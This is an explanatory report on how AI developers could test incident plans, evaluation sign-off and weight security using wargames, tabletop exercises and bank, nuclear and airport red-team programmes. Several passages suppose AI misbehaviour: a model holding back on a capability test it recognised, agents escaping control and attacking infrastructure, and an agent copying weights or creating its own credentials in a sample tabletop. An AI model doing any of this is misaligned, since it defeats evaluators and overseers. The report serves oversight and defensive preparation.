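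A developer could use this method to test evaluation sign-off. It could give ten teams the same alarming test result, showing five the evaluator's full report and five a manager's summary. If all five teams with the full report delayed the launch and only one of the others did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. A smaller gap would be hard to interpret. Ten suitable teams would be hard to find. A company has one chief executive and perhaps a handful of people who really sign off evaluations, so most of the players would be stand-ins. If the real signers played repeatedly, they would learn from each game, and the results would no longer be independent.

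Lin-Greenberg and colleagues want other researchers to test their claim about realism. Tecott doubts that wargames are realistic enough, even if they are more realistic than surveys, because players who destroy a city on paper do not feel what a leader would feel. But Tecott also thinks Lin-Greenberg and colleagues are too cautious about prediction, because researchers who repeat a well-designed game many times should be able to revise their estimate of how likely a behaviour is. This seems right and is compatible with what the officials told GAO about single games.

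Good games are also hard to tell from bad ones. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, complained that wargamers had no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game was fatally flawed, and that organizational politics too often determined the verdict. By 2023, GAO had identified 13 quality principles common to ten sets of US and British guidance. This agreement is progress, but it doesn't show that games that follow the principles give more accurate answers.

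Checking that would require good records, which the Pentagon lacks. GAO found that its central repository of wargames was incomplete and that some officials responsible for wargaming had never heard of it. Some results were never recorded, and others were never shared outside the office that had paid for the game. By GAO's latest count, seven of its ten recommendations remain open, including one for a department-wide approach to sharing wargame data. A developer is much smaller and could keep a complete list of its exercises, including the embarrassing ones. Without such a list, it could report five successful exercises and leave out fifteen that went worse.

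### Testing a plan by argument

Some military red teams read a plan and argue against it instead of playing the enemy. This takes less time than a game and can start while the plan is still a draft. The UK Ministry of Defence teaches formal techniques for this in the third edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook*. One is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which a team lists rival explanations and looks for evidence that would rule each one out. A team at a developer could use it to investigate why a model scored low on a dangerous-capability test. The model may lack the capability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or the model may have recognized the test and held back.

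The US Army's red team school at Fort Leavenworth also taught ways of collecting objections anonymously. Anonymity helps because a junior officer who sees a flaw in a general's plan may be unwilling to point it out, however strong the argument.

Companies often use a simpler method and ask someone at the meeting to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers compared groups that heard an apparently sincere dissenter with groups that heard an assigned devil's advocate. They tested three versions of the advocate, varying whether the group knew the advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the argument. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell and colleagues found that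 a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

These were laboratory groups with little at stake, and a devil's advocate may still be better than no dissent. But if evaluation sign-off works the same way, appointing a critic to the release meeting may leave everyone more confident without changing anyone's mind. A developer would probably do better to find an evaluator who really thinks the launch is a mistake, give that person time to speak, and protect them afterwards.

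### Is it useful to rehearse an AI incident in advance?

Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, objects to much of the thinking done in advance about AI incidents. Valentine's example is *Catching AIs red-handed*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris on what a company should do after catching a model trying to escape its control. Valentine grants that events in 2026 made the essay look prescient and that some of the people behind it helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, but doubts that the analysis helped the investigators.

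Valentine argues that most advance analysis will be wrong, because it is hard to foresee an incident years ahead. Even correct analysis would be redundant, because once the incident happens, investigators will have direct evidence and be busy with practical details. Valentine makes an exception for wargames, which can be useful when they inform present decisions.

The objection works well against general advice. An investigator who has just caught a model misbehaving doesn't need an essay to think of looking for other cases. But the dilemma leaves out preparations that take time. For example, Valentine mocks the suggestion to run improved monitoring over past logs. That idea is obvious after an incident, but investigators can follow it only if the company decided months earlier to keep the logs.

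An exercise can prompt that kind of action. Suppose that in the game about stolen weights, the engineer on duty finds the right account but lacks permission to disable it. The only person with permission is on leave, and the number listed for the cloud provider's emergency desk no longer works. The company can grant the permission, name a deputy and correct the number the next morning. All three changes would also help in very different incidents. But a careless employee or an intruder could misuse a wider power to shut things down, so the company would have to decide how far to extend it.

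The British Army had a similar experience in 1905, when Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. France would have lost before the British arrived. One of the game's architects made sure the results came up in Parliament, and the government reworked its plans for mobilization and transport. The UK Ministry of Defence partly credits the game for the army being in the right place in 1914. The ministry promotes wargames and may overstate this one's influence, but the game did reveal a shortage of ships that planners could fix in peacetime.

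Practice may also help people think more clearly in a crisis, but the evidence is less direct. Wong and Heath have argued that little research confirms this effect. A reply in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites wider research on learning through experience, which is relevant but doesn't establish that an afternoon's game will improve an engineer's judgement a year later. A developer has a stronger reason to run a wargame if it intends to change something afterwards. Before the game, it could give one person the authority to change permissions, contact lists and stopping rules, and set a deadline for that person to act on the findings.

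## What have tabletop exercises on AI incidents shown so far?

A tabletop exercise is an easier way than a wargame to explore how people would handle an AI incident, because it needs only a scenario, a facilitator and an afternoon. Most AI tabletops with published results are about what governments would do. AI companies have sent staff to some of them, and at least one company runs its own exercises, but no published results show how well a particular developer's procedures worked.

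| Exercise | Scenario | Who took part | Whose response it examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two exercises in 2024 | A cyber incident involving an AI system | About 150 specialists from companies and governments | Companies and government agencies sharing information |
| RAND Europe, three sessions, results in 2026 | Criminals misuse a national AI model | 15 to 20 senior officials per session | European governments |
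| RAND's Robot Insurgency, four runs in 2025 | AI agents beyond human control attack infrastructure | 50 officials, former officials and analysts | The US government |
| RAND's Viral Uplift, ten runs, results in 2026 | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | 119 officials, analysts and other experts | The US government |
| AI 2027 tabletop, more than 30 runs | The US and China race towards superintelligence | 8 to 14 people per run, some from AI developers | Governments, companies and the AI itself |
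| OpenAI's own exercises | Not public | OpenAI teams | Not public |

### CISA's exercises with AI companies

In June 2024 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI took part, as did the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA's incomplete list of participants did not include Anthropic or Google. The group worked through a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organizations. Participants said afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

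At a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the playbook CISA was writing for AI security incidents. The goals of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* included examining how companies respond to a multi-stage incident and finding weaknesses in their response plans.

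Of the exercises with published results, these two came closest to testing a developer's procedures. But CISA released the scenarios and a shared playbook without reporting how each company did. The companies may have attended only on condition of confidentiality, since few heads of security would join an exercise if a government agency might publish their mistakes. OpenAI may have learned a good deal about its own plan that day, but outsiders can't tell from what CISA published.

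CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with the information. CISA promised regular updates, but the arrangements around the playbook soon weakened. In March the Department of Homeland Security dismantled a forum in which companies and agencies worked together on infrastructure security. In July the unit that led the work on the playbook lost more than 100 contractors when a contract expired, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. In September Congress allowed the law protecting companies from liability for sharing such information to lapse. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) was still calling for a fix the following February.

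CISA has since moved its announcement of the playbook to an archive for possibly outdated material, though this doesn't mean it withdrew the playbook. Companies can still follow it, but they will share less information if they fear lawsuits, and sharing will achieve less if the agency has too few people to read what they send. Two exercises in 2024 could not test for either problem. A developer whose incident plan includes a call to CISA should check who at the agency now handles such calls.

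### Governments need to know what the developer knows

RAND, a US research organization, has published most of the other results. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others, so the published reports cover only a fraction of them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that could do every intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition.

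*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a national cabinet. Their government had backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting the government's mistake and opposing a company it had funded. Then a rival model appeared that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Anyone could download its weights, so the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer.

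The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They could also judge how dangerous FlowGPT was only from what its developer chose to tell them. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, their own technical experts, and a set route for getting information from developers.

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario had a similar problem. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which they played the US president's senior national security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, were spreading around the world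 and had begun to take over factories.

The right response depended on who or what was behind the attack. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but if an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. Because they could hardly do both, they asked for a faster way to identify an attacker and looked for steps that would be right whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised. They also believed the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and wanted one.

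Some of these findings follow from how RAND designed the game. The organizers withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so players in all four runs predictably wanted to know it. Players also asked for new capabilities, which is easy when they don't have to pay for them. The finding that the best responses to different attackers conflicted is more informative, because players had to work it out themselves. Smith and colleagues count 33 of the 50 players as analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 as current or former government officials. One run had only one official among its 12 players. The results are therefore largely informed opinion about how the government should act, and weaker evidence of how it would act.

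RAND's other published games are also about government. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the players' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) used the same format for another AI crisis. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The exercise led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which urges governments to assess the most serious scenarios immediately.

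A developer can still learn from these games that officials in a crisis will ask what the model can do, who has a copy and whether anyone can shut it off. But the European officials all played ministers, so nobody had to answer as the company. A real developer might take two days to find out who had a copy. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND tabletops, suggests that developers keep formal escalation routes. That is sensible, but someone would still have to test the routes.

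### Games with an AI company at the table

Some games include AI companies as players. In Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules in 2019, teams play countries and companies that are trying to build radically transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators later drew lessons from nearly four years of games, with structured questioning by an independent party. Facilitators can notice patterns across many games that a single group would miss. But these lessons depend on the facilitators' judgement, and they concern the race to build AI more than the workings of any one company.

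The AI 2027 tabletop is based on a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The four-hour game opens in April 2027, when a US company has built an AI that is better than any human programmer and China has already stolen its weights. The organizers doubt that any such company will soon have security good enough to stop China.

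They may be right, and their starting point makes sense for a game about what governments do next. But a developer most needs to test the theft itself, which in this game happens before play begins. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few with a third world war. These outcomes partly reflect the pace the organizers set and the people they invited, so they are poor estimates of what will happen.

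The game also moves too fast to show a company's procedures. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One of them represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI, whose values depended on a dice roll. Each half-hour round covered several months. At that speed, players can decide that a company pauses its research, but they won't find out whether the engineer who has to stop the job can access the system.

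### What companies rehearse in private

AI companies hold exercises privately. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that in October 2026 executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and said that it didn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

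OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, but it leaves out who takes part, how often, and whether any scenario involves stolen weights or a training run that someone must stop. The company may rehearse both scenarios. However, it deprioritized its yearly safety drills in 2025, and a spokesperson's sentence about exercises doesn't mean it has reinstated them. Anthropic's silence is even harder to interpret, since a company with an excellent programme might also decline to discuss it.

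The planning Curi describes mainly aimed to educate members of Congress before a catastrophe, so that the companies could influence the laws that followed. Companies are entitled to prepare for this. An exercise of this kind could test whether executives have a clear message and know which politicians to call. It would be a poor test of internal controls, such as whether an alert reaches the right person, because the scenario starts after the harm is public.

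Participants in the government games also discussed public communication. Players in two of the four Robot Insurgency runs talked about how to prevent panic, and the European officials thought specific advice for the people most at risk would help more than broad warnings. Neither group had to issue a statement to a real audience.

### Do tabletops improve performance?

People often leave an exercise feeling that it helped. The AI Futures Project found its game useful for its own thinking and says many participants did too. These reports only show what people thought of the exercise, since someone can feel much better prepared and still call the wrong person a month later.

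Like a wargame, a tabletop can expose faults in a plan. Once the company corrects them, the plan is better even if no one remembers the exercise. CISA's second exercise had a similar purpose, letting participants try out the playbook while the agency could still change it.

It is harder to show that a tabletop improves the people who take part. Suppose hospital staff discuss a power failure in a tabletop exercise, and their average rating of their own readiness rises from 5 to 8 out of 10. Those ratings measure their confidence. A quiz on where to find the backup equipment would measure their knowledge. To measure behaviour, the hospital would have to simulate a power failure and time how long staff took to move the first ventilator-dependent patient.

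Even a faster response would not prove that the tabletop had caused it. The most motivated wards may have volunteered for it, or every ward may have improved because of an earlier drill. A fairer study would choose half the wards at random, hold the tabletop only there, and run the same drill on every ward some months later. The observers timing the drill should not know which wards had taken part in the tabletop.

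In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, notetakers recorded the questions players struggled with and the plans and capabilities they wanted, which produced a list of needs. The exercise wasn't designed to show, and didn't show, whether those players would handle a second crisis better than people who had never played. Wong and Heath's complaint about the lack of research on wargames applies here too.

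Confidence can do harm when it exceeds performance. A launch team that feels it handled a discussion well may see no need for a drill, and so never learn that its tool for revoking access takes three hours to work.

An AI developer with several on-call teams could run a small version of the hospital study. It could randomly assign half the teams to a tabletop exercise, send every team the same fabricated alert six weeks later, and record how long each took to reach someone who could stop the job. With perhaps a dozen teams, only a large difference would be detectable. The teams would also have to avoid discussing the exercise with each other, which would be hard for colleagues who see each other regularly.

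### A tabletop for the day before a launch

The company, model and incident plan in this example are fictional. It is four o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon, and the company will release its new model at ten the next morning. Then the company receives a report that a copy of the weights may have left the network. The exercise takes 90 minutes and covers five hours of the scenario.

Seven people play their own jobs: the security engineer on duty, the head of security, the head of infrastructure, the launch manager, the company's lawyer, the head of communications and the chief executive. A facilitator from outside the launch team hands out the injects, and a recorder notes who says what and when. Both have the written incident plan in front of them, but the players first answer from memory, since that is probably how they would begin in a real incident.

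Before discussing each inject, the players write down what they would do and who they think has the authority to decide. Otherwise the chief executive may speak first and everyone else may agree, and the recorder would never learn that some of them had a different answer.

| Story time | Inject | Decision it forces | Answer in the written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Overnight, 900 gigabytes went from a machine that can read the weights to an outside storage account that nobody recognizes | Is this an incident yet, and who is in charge? | The engineer on duty declares a suspected theft without waiting for proof, and leads until the head of security takes over |
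| 16:50 | The transfer used the credentials of an AI agent that is preparing the launch; revoking them would halt its work for about 12 hours | Cut off the agent now or investigate first? | Save the logs and revoke the credentials at once; the launch date is not a reason to wait |
| 18:30 | The size of the file fits a compressed copy of the new model, but also a routine backup; investigators need until noon tomorrow | Does the release go ahead at ten? | The head of security puts the release on hold; only the chief executive can overrule this, in writing, and the board must hear the same evening |
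| 21:00 | A journalist says that a stranger is offering to sell the model, and wants a comment within an hour | Whom does the company tell, and in what order? | The lawyer calls the company's government contact; communications then confirms an investigation without guessing at the result |

The first inject tests for the problem that slowed the European officials, who had not agreed when a worrying event became a crisis. If the players spend 20 minutes discussing whether 900 gigabytes is a lot, either the plan's threshold is too vague or the players don't know it.

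By the second inject, the company could only just make its launch even if it revoked the agent's credentials immediately, so the launch manager has a good reason to ask for more evidence. The players also don't know whether a thief stole the credentials, an employee misused them or the agent copied the file by itself. Revoking the credentials is right in all three cases, and as in Robot Insurgency, it helps to have such a step.

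The third decision is the hardest, and the plan may be wrong about it. A launch manager could reasonably argue that a delay won't bring stolen weights back. The head of security could reply that the company approved the release assuming the weights were safe, and that the people who should be investigating would spend the morning on the launch. If the players have better reasons for their choice than the company had for the plan, the company should change the plan. The recorder should therefore note disagreements with the plan without automatically counting them as mistakes.

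The journalist comes last on purpose. Given the chance, a room of executives may spend the whole session polishing a statement.

Suppose that at 18:30 the head of security writes that the launch manager decides, while the launch manager writes that the head of security does. The incident plan names the head of security. But the launch checklist, which staff actually use on the day, tells the launch manager to make the final decision. The recorder would enter the gap like this:

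- **What happened:** Two people each thought that the other could stop the release, and it took 11 minutes to settle the question.
- **Cause:** The incident plan and the launch checklist contradict each other.
- **Owner:** The chief operating officer, who can change both documents.
- **Deadline:** Two weeks, or before the next release if that is sooner.
- **Proof that it is fixed:** A corrected checklist, and a drill in which the head of security puts a test release on hold outside office hours.

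The facilitator closes the entry after seeing the proof. The owner can't close it, because an owner with a deadline may be tempted to count an email about the checklist as a correction. If the entry is still open at the deadline, it goes to the board. Six months later, the company can give the same inject to different staff to see whether the confusion has returned.

The recorder should also list the answers that participants had to accept without checking. For example, a participant can say "revoke the agent's credentials" in a few seconds, but doing it requires someone to find every credential the agent holds, including any it created for itself, and check that they have all stopped working.

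## How do banks, nuclear plants and airports test themselves with live attackers?

Banks, nuclear plants and airports run live tests, in which someone plays the intruder, as well as tabletop exercises. A live test can check claims that a tabletop exercise can't, such as a head of security's claim that the night shift would notice an intruder. Some of these programmes have run for more than a decade and publish part of their results. None of the results come from AI companies, but they show what organizational red teaming tends to find and how its design affects what the results mean.

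### How regulators have banks attacked

The UK started its programme, CBEST, in 2014. A regulator can ask a firm to take a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, or a firm can volunteer, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European equivalent, TIBER-EU, is a common manual that national authorities can adopt. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further by requiring the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a live test at least every three years, unless the regulator sets a different interval. The European Commission's detailed rules single out the most important banks, the largest trading venues, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, among others. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests at the euro area's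 most significant banks and uses TIBER-EU for them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

Regulators call the method threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate the criminals, foreign states or insiders most likely to target that particular firm.

A test begins with the services that matter most, such as payments. In the UK, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the regulator identifies these services, the firm names the systems that support them, and the two agree on what the testers should try to achieve. In the EU, under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the firm assesses which critical functions the test should cover, and the regulator validates its choice. Each system should also have at least one "flag", an objective that the testers must try to reach. The regulator's role in scoping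 matters because a firm that chose alone could leave out its weakest system.

Next, an outside company studies the firm as an attacker would and works out who might want to attack it, and how. This takes about four weeks in the EU and ten in the UK. The company turns its findings into scenarios, and in CBEST it must consider a malicious insider and a compromised supplier. EU firms must use an outside intelligence company even when their own staff do the testing. If one company supplies both the intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two teams separate. Otherwise the testers could pick threats they already know how to imitate.

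The testers then attack the firm's live systems. In the EU, the attack alone lasts at least 12 weeks, while CBEST typically allows about 14 weeks for planning, attack and review together. Only the control team knows about the test. CBEST delays its assessment of the firm's threat-intelligence staff until the attack is over, because the questions would reveal the test.

Real attackers can spend months preparing and can break the law, while testers have less time and must obey it. To compensate, the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network that they failed to enter in time, so that they can test the defences further inside. Both frameworks require the testers to record this help, because reaching a flag after three leg-ups is very different from reaching it unaided.

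Defenders sometimes catch the testers. In the EU, the control team then proposes a way to continue in secret, which the regulator's test manager must approve. As a last resort, the testers can continue with the defenders aware of the test. The Commission allows them to use a wargame at this point to test strategic decisions.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Under TIBER-EU, the testers report within four weeks, and the defenders then compare their own records with the testers' timeline. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together, step by step. Suppose the testers entered a payment system at 2 a.m. and an analyst dismissed an alert four minutes later. The testers would know only that nobody stopped them, and the analyst would remember only another false alarm. The replay would show that the software detected the intrusion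 but the analyst misjudged the alert. The two sides also discuss what the testers could have done with more time.

The firm then writes a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the staff responsible for fixing it, and the risk of leaving it alone. In the UK, the regulator tracks these fixes for six to twelve months or longer. In the EU, the regulator also signs an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that other countries' authorities can accept the test. The attestation lists any critical functions in scope that the testers never reached. Neither framework has a pass mark, so the attestation does not certify that the firm's security is good.

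A CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average, and a TIBER-EU test can take more than a year if each stage takes all the time it is allowed. The ECB says tests are only about every three years because of the cost and resources involved. An AI developer may replace its best model and much of its infrastructure several times in three years, so it would probably need smaller tests between the full ones.

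### What the bank tests find

The most recent results in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) cover 13 tests, in which attackers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. The weaknesses were often basic. Some firms had weak passwords or gave accounts more access than they needed, and some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Because their monitoring was poorly tuned, some firms were slow to notice the attack or missed data leaving the network.

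The figure of 469 is hard to interpret because the Bank does not report how many tactics failed, how many flags the testers reached, or how much help they had. A long and thorough test could also produce more successes than a short one at a less secure firm.

Tests keep finding similar weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported that its findings "again" highlighted the importance of basic precautions. Each report covers a different group of firms, so the repetition doesn't show whether individual firms learn from the tests. Regulators would have to compare a firm's results across several tests to find out. The Bank encourages firms to change testers each time, which brings in new methods but makes this comparison harder.

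Because the tests have no pass mark, firms have less reason to argue for a narrow scope, warn their defenders or press the testers to soften their report. CBEST requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of doing any of these. The drawback of having no pass mark is that customers and investors can't learn from the published reports how any particular bank did. The ECB also warns regulators that tests are "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

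### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades its force-on-force inspections, in which a trained team stages an armed attack on a nuclear power plant using laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The attackers try to reach a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or spent fuel, and to simulate destroying it, while the plant's guards try to stop them. The NRC inspects each plant this way at least once every three years, usually with two mock attacks.

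The attackers represent the "design basis threat", the adversary that the NRC says a plant must be able to defeat. The NRC publishes the threat's general features, such as possible help from an insider, but keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons secret. Defining the threat gives the grade a clear meaning, because a plant is responsible for stopping only this adversary.

An exercise is rated ineffective if the guards fail to protect a complete set of equipment, and indeterminate if problems with the exercise prevent a fair judgement. There is also a marginal grade. In 2023, the NRC held 35 exercises and rated 33 effective, one ineffective and one indeterminate. The exercises took place in 18 of that year's 184 security inspections, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024). The result was similar in 2014, when guards failed in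 one of 23 exercises, as the trade magazine POWER reported.

If a plant fails, it must add protection before the inspectors leave. The NRC must also report the results to Congress, and it sent the report for 2025 in June (NRC, 2026). The public can see totals, but the NRC withheld the part of the report that contains the detailed findings for 2023.

A pass rate of about 94% is reassuring only if the exercises are realistic, and critics have long disputed that they are. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), GAO found that the NRC held exercises infrequently, that plants added guards or barriers for them, and that the attackers had not trained to fight like terrorists. The NRC has since adopted the three-year cycle and a specially trained attack force.

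Plants still know weeks in advance when the exercise will take place. The notice lets a plant schedule one group of guards for the exercise and another to protect the reactor from a real attack. It also avoids surprising people who carry loaded weapons, which would be dangerous. But the guards who take part expect an attack that week, so the exercise is a better test of whether they can win a fight than of whether a bored guard would notice an attack.

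Critics have also questioned who defines the threat and who plays the attackers. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examined how the NRC revised the design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and found that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. GAO warned that the changes could appear to reflect what companies thought they could afford to defend against, though it did not conclude that the industry had dictated them. In 2004, the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The NRC kept control of the grading, which limited the conflict of interest but didn't remove it, because attackers can hold back in ways an inspector may not notice.

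Defenders can cheat too. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant that the US Department of Energy tests under its own programme, won all four of their mock battles, although computer simulations had predicted they would lose at least two. The department's inspector general found in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had seen the simulations beforehand and that this had tainted the results. Officials became suspicious because they had a prediction to compare with the score. A developer could use the same safeguard by having its testers write down, before an exercise, how far they expect to get.

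### Undercover tests at airports

POWER's article also pointed out that nuclear guards had done far better than US airport screeners. Department of Homeland Security teams posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to a leak reported in ABC News's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). The screeners caught about 4% of the attempts. A source familiar with a later round put the failure rate near 80%, according to ABC News's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017).

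Both figures are old, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, has since changed its training and equipment. It keeps detection rates classified, so the public has old leaks rather than a regular series of results.

The lack of warning may well explain part of why screeners did worse, but the tasks also differ. A screener has seconds to find one hidden object among thousands of harmless bags, while a nuclear guard responds to an obvious assault. The airport testers also knew the system's weaknesses unusually well. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, had called such testers "super terrorists". Their success rate is good evidence that a well-informed smuggler could get through, but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary one would.

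Immediately after the 2015 leak, the department reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered new training for screeners, but deeper problems took longer to fix. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes a process that the TSA created in 2015 to address weaknesses found by its own covert tests. Inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them through the process. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

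### Undercover tests of a licensing office

GAO has also tested how regulators vet applications by creating fictitious companies and seeking permission to buy radioactive materials usable in a dirty bomb. In the first of these tests, described in *Nuclear Security* (2007), the NRC issued a fictitious company a genuine licence within 28 days.

The NRC then tightened its checks. GAO tried again with three fictitious companies for another report called *Nuclear Security* (2016). Two failed to get a licence, but the third got one from a state regulator, whose officials had visited the company's premises but accepted its assurances about security measures it had not yet put in place. Sellers then agreed to supply the investigators with a dangerous quantity of material. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators ordered material from two sellers, paid, and refused the shipments on delivery.

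With one success in three attempts, these tests are too few to show reliably how often false applications are detected. But they found a failure that an audit could have missed. An auditor checking the 2016 file would have seen that officials made the required visit, while the undercover application showed that the visit had not prevented the wrong decision.

### Fake phishing emails

Companies often attack their own staff on a much larger scale by sending fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees who click usually see a training page. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training helps by sending ten fake phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training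 after a click, or none.

Employees in the trained groups failed only 1.7% less often than those in the untrained group. Having recently completed the organization's annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

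The fake emails were more useful as a measurement. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A security team could make its company look safe or careless by choosing which email to send. A falling click rate is evidence of improvement only if the emails remain equally convincing. By the eighth month, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once, so an employer should plan for someone clicking on a real attacker's email.

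The study took place at one health system and tested training as companies commonly deliver it. Longer or more personal training might work better. A team exercise also differs from a message to one busy person, so the findings don't show that drills are useless. They do suggest that organizations shouldn't rely on the experience of being fooled to fix the problem. Under TIBER-EU, when testers deceive someone, the organization should find out why it worked and fix the weakness, for example by limiting what an attacker can access with a stolen password.

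### What a regulator adds

The tests differ in who designs them, who is warned and who judges the outcome.

| Test | Who sets the threat | Who knows beforehand | Who grades it | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks (CBEST and TIBER-EU) | An outside intelligence company, with the regulator's review | The control team, a few senior leaders, the outside companies and the regulator | No pass or fail; the regulator reviews the findings | Repairs that the regulator reviews |
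| Nuclear plants | The NRC | The plant, weeks ahead, but not the attackers' plan | The NRC | Extra protection at once, and possible enforcement |
| Airport checkpoints | Government testers | The testers and a few officials | The department's inspector general or the TSA | New training; in 2015, the acting head's job |
| Radioactive materials licences | GAO | GAO's investigators | GAO | A public report and recommendations |
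| Phishing at the health system | The researchers and the employer | The researchers and some security staff | The researchers, from clicks | For most groups, a page of training |

An AI developer could copy much of this without waiting for a new law. It could appoint a control team, hire separate companies for intelligence and testing, keep the test secret from the defenders for 12 weeks, and replay the attack with them afterwards. A bank-style test would be particularly well suited to testing the security of model weights.

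Other features depend on an authority outside the company. Financial regulators can order a test that a bank would rather postpone, reject a scope that leaves out an important system, and refuse to recognize a test if someone warned the defenders. They can also compare confidential results from many firms and publish the common weaknesses. AI developers currently have no regulator that does these things. A developer can hire the same testers as a bank, but it can also end their contract and need not tell anyone else about the test.

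AI developers also have no equivalent of the design basis threat, the NRC's definition of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop. A plant can lobby the NRC to leave a weapon out, but it can't change the definition on its own. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its own security standard had to stop, and it didn't need anyone's permission.

A developer could imitate some of these powers by contract. For example, it could require its testers to tell the board directly if managers narrow the scope or tip off the defenders. This would be weaker than the duty in CBEST, because the board also answers for the company's reputation and may prefer to keep a bad result quiet. But it would still make it harder for managers to hide a failed test from the board.

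## How could controls on access to model weights be tested?

In a bank-style live test, testers work towards a specific target in each important system. At an AI developer, the obvious target is the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and can do so without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

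### What protects the weights

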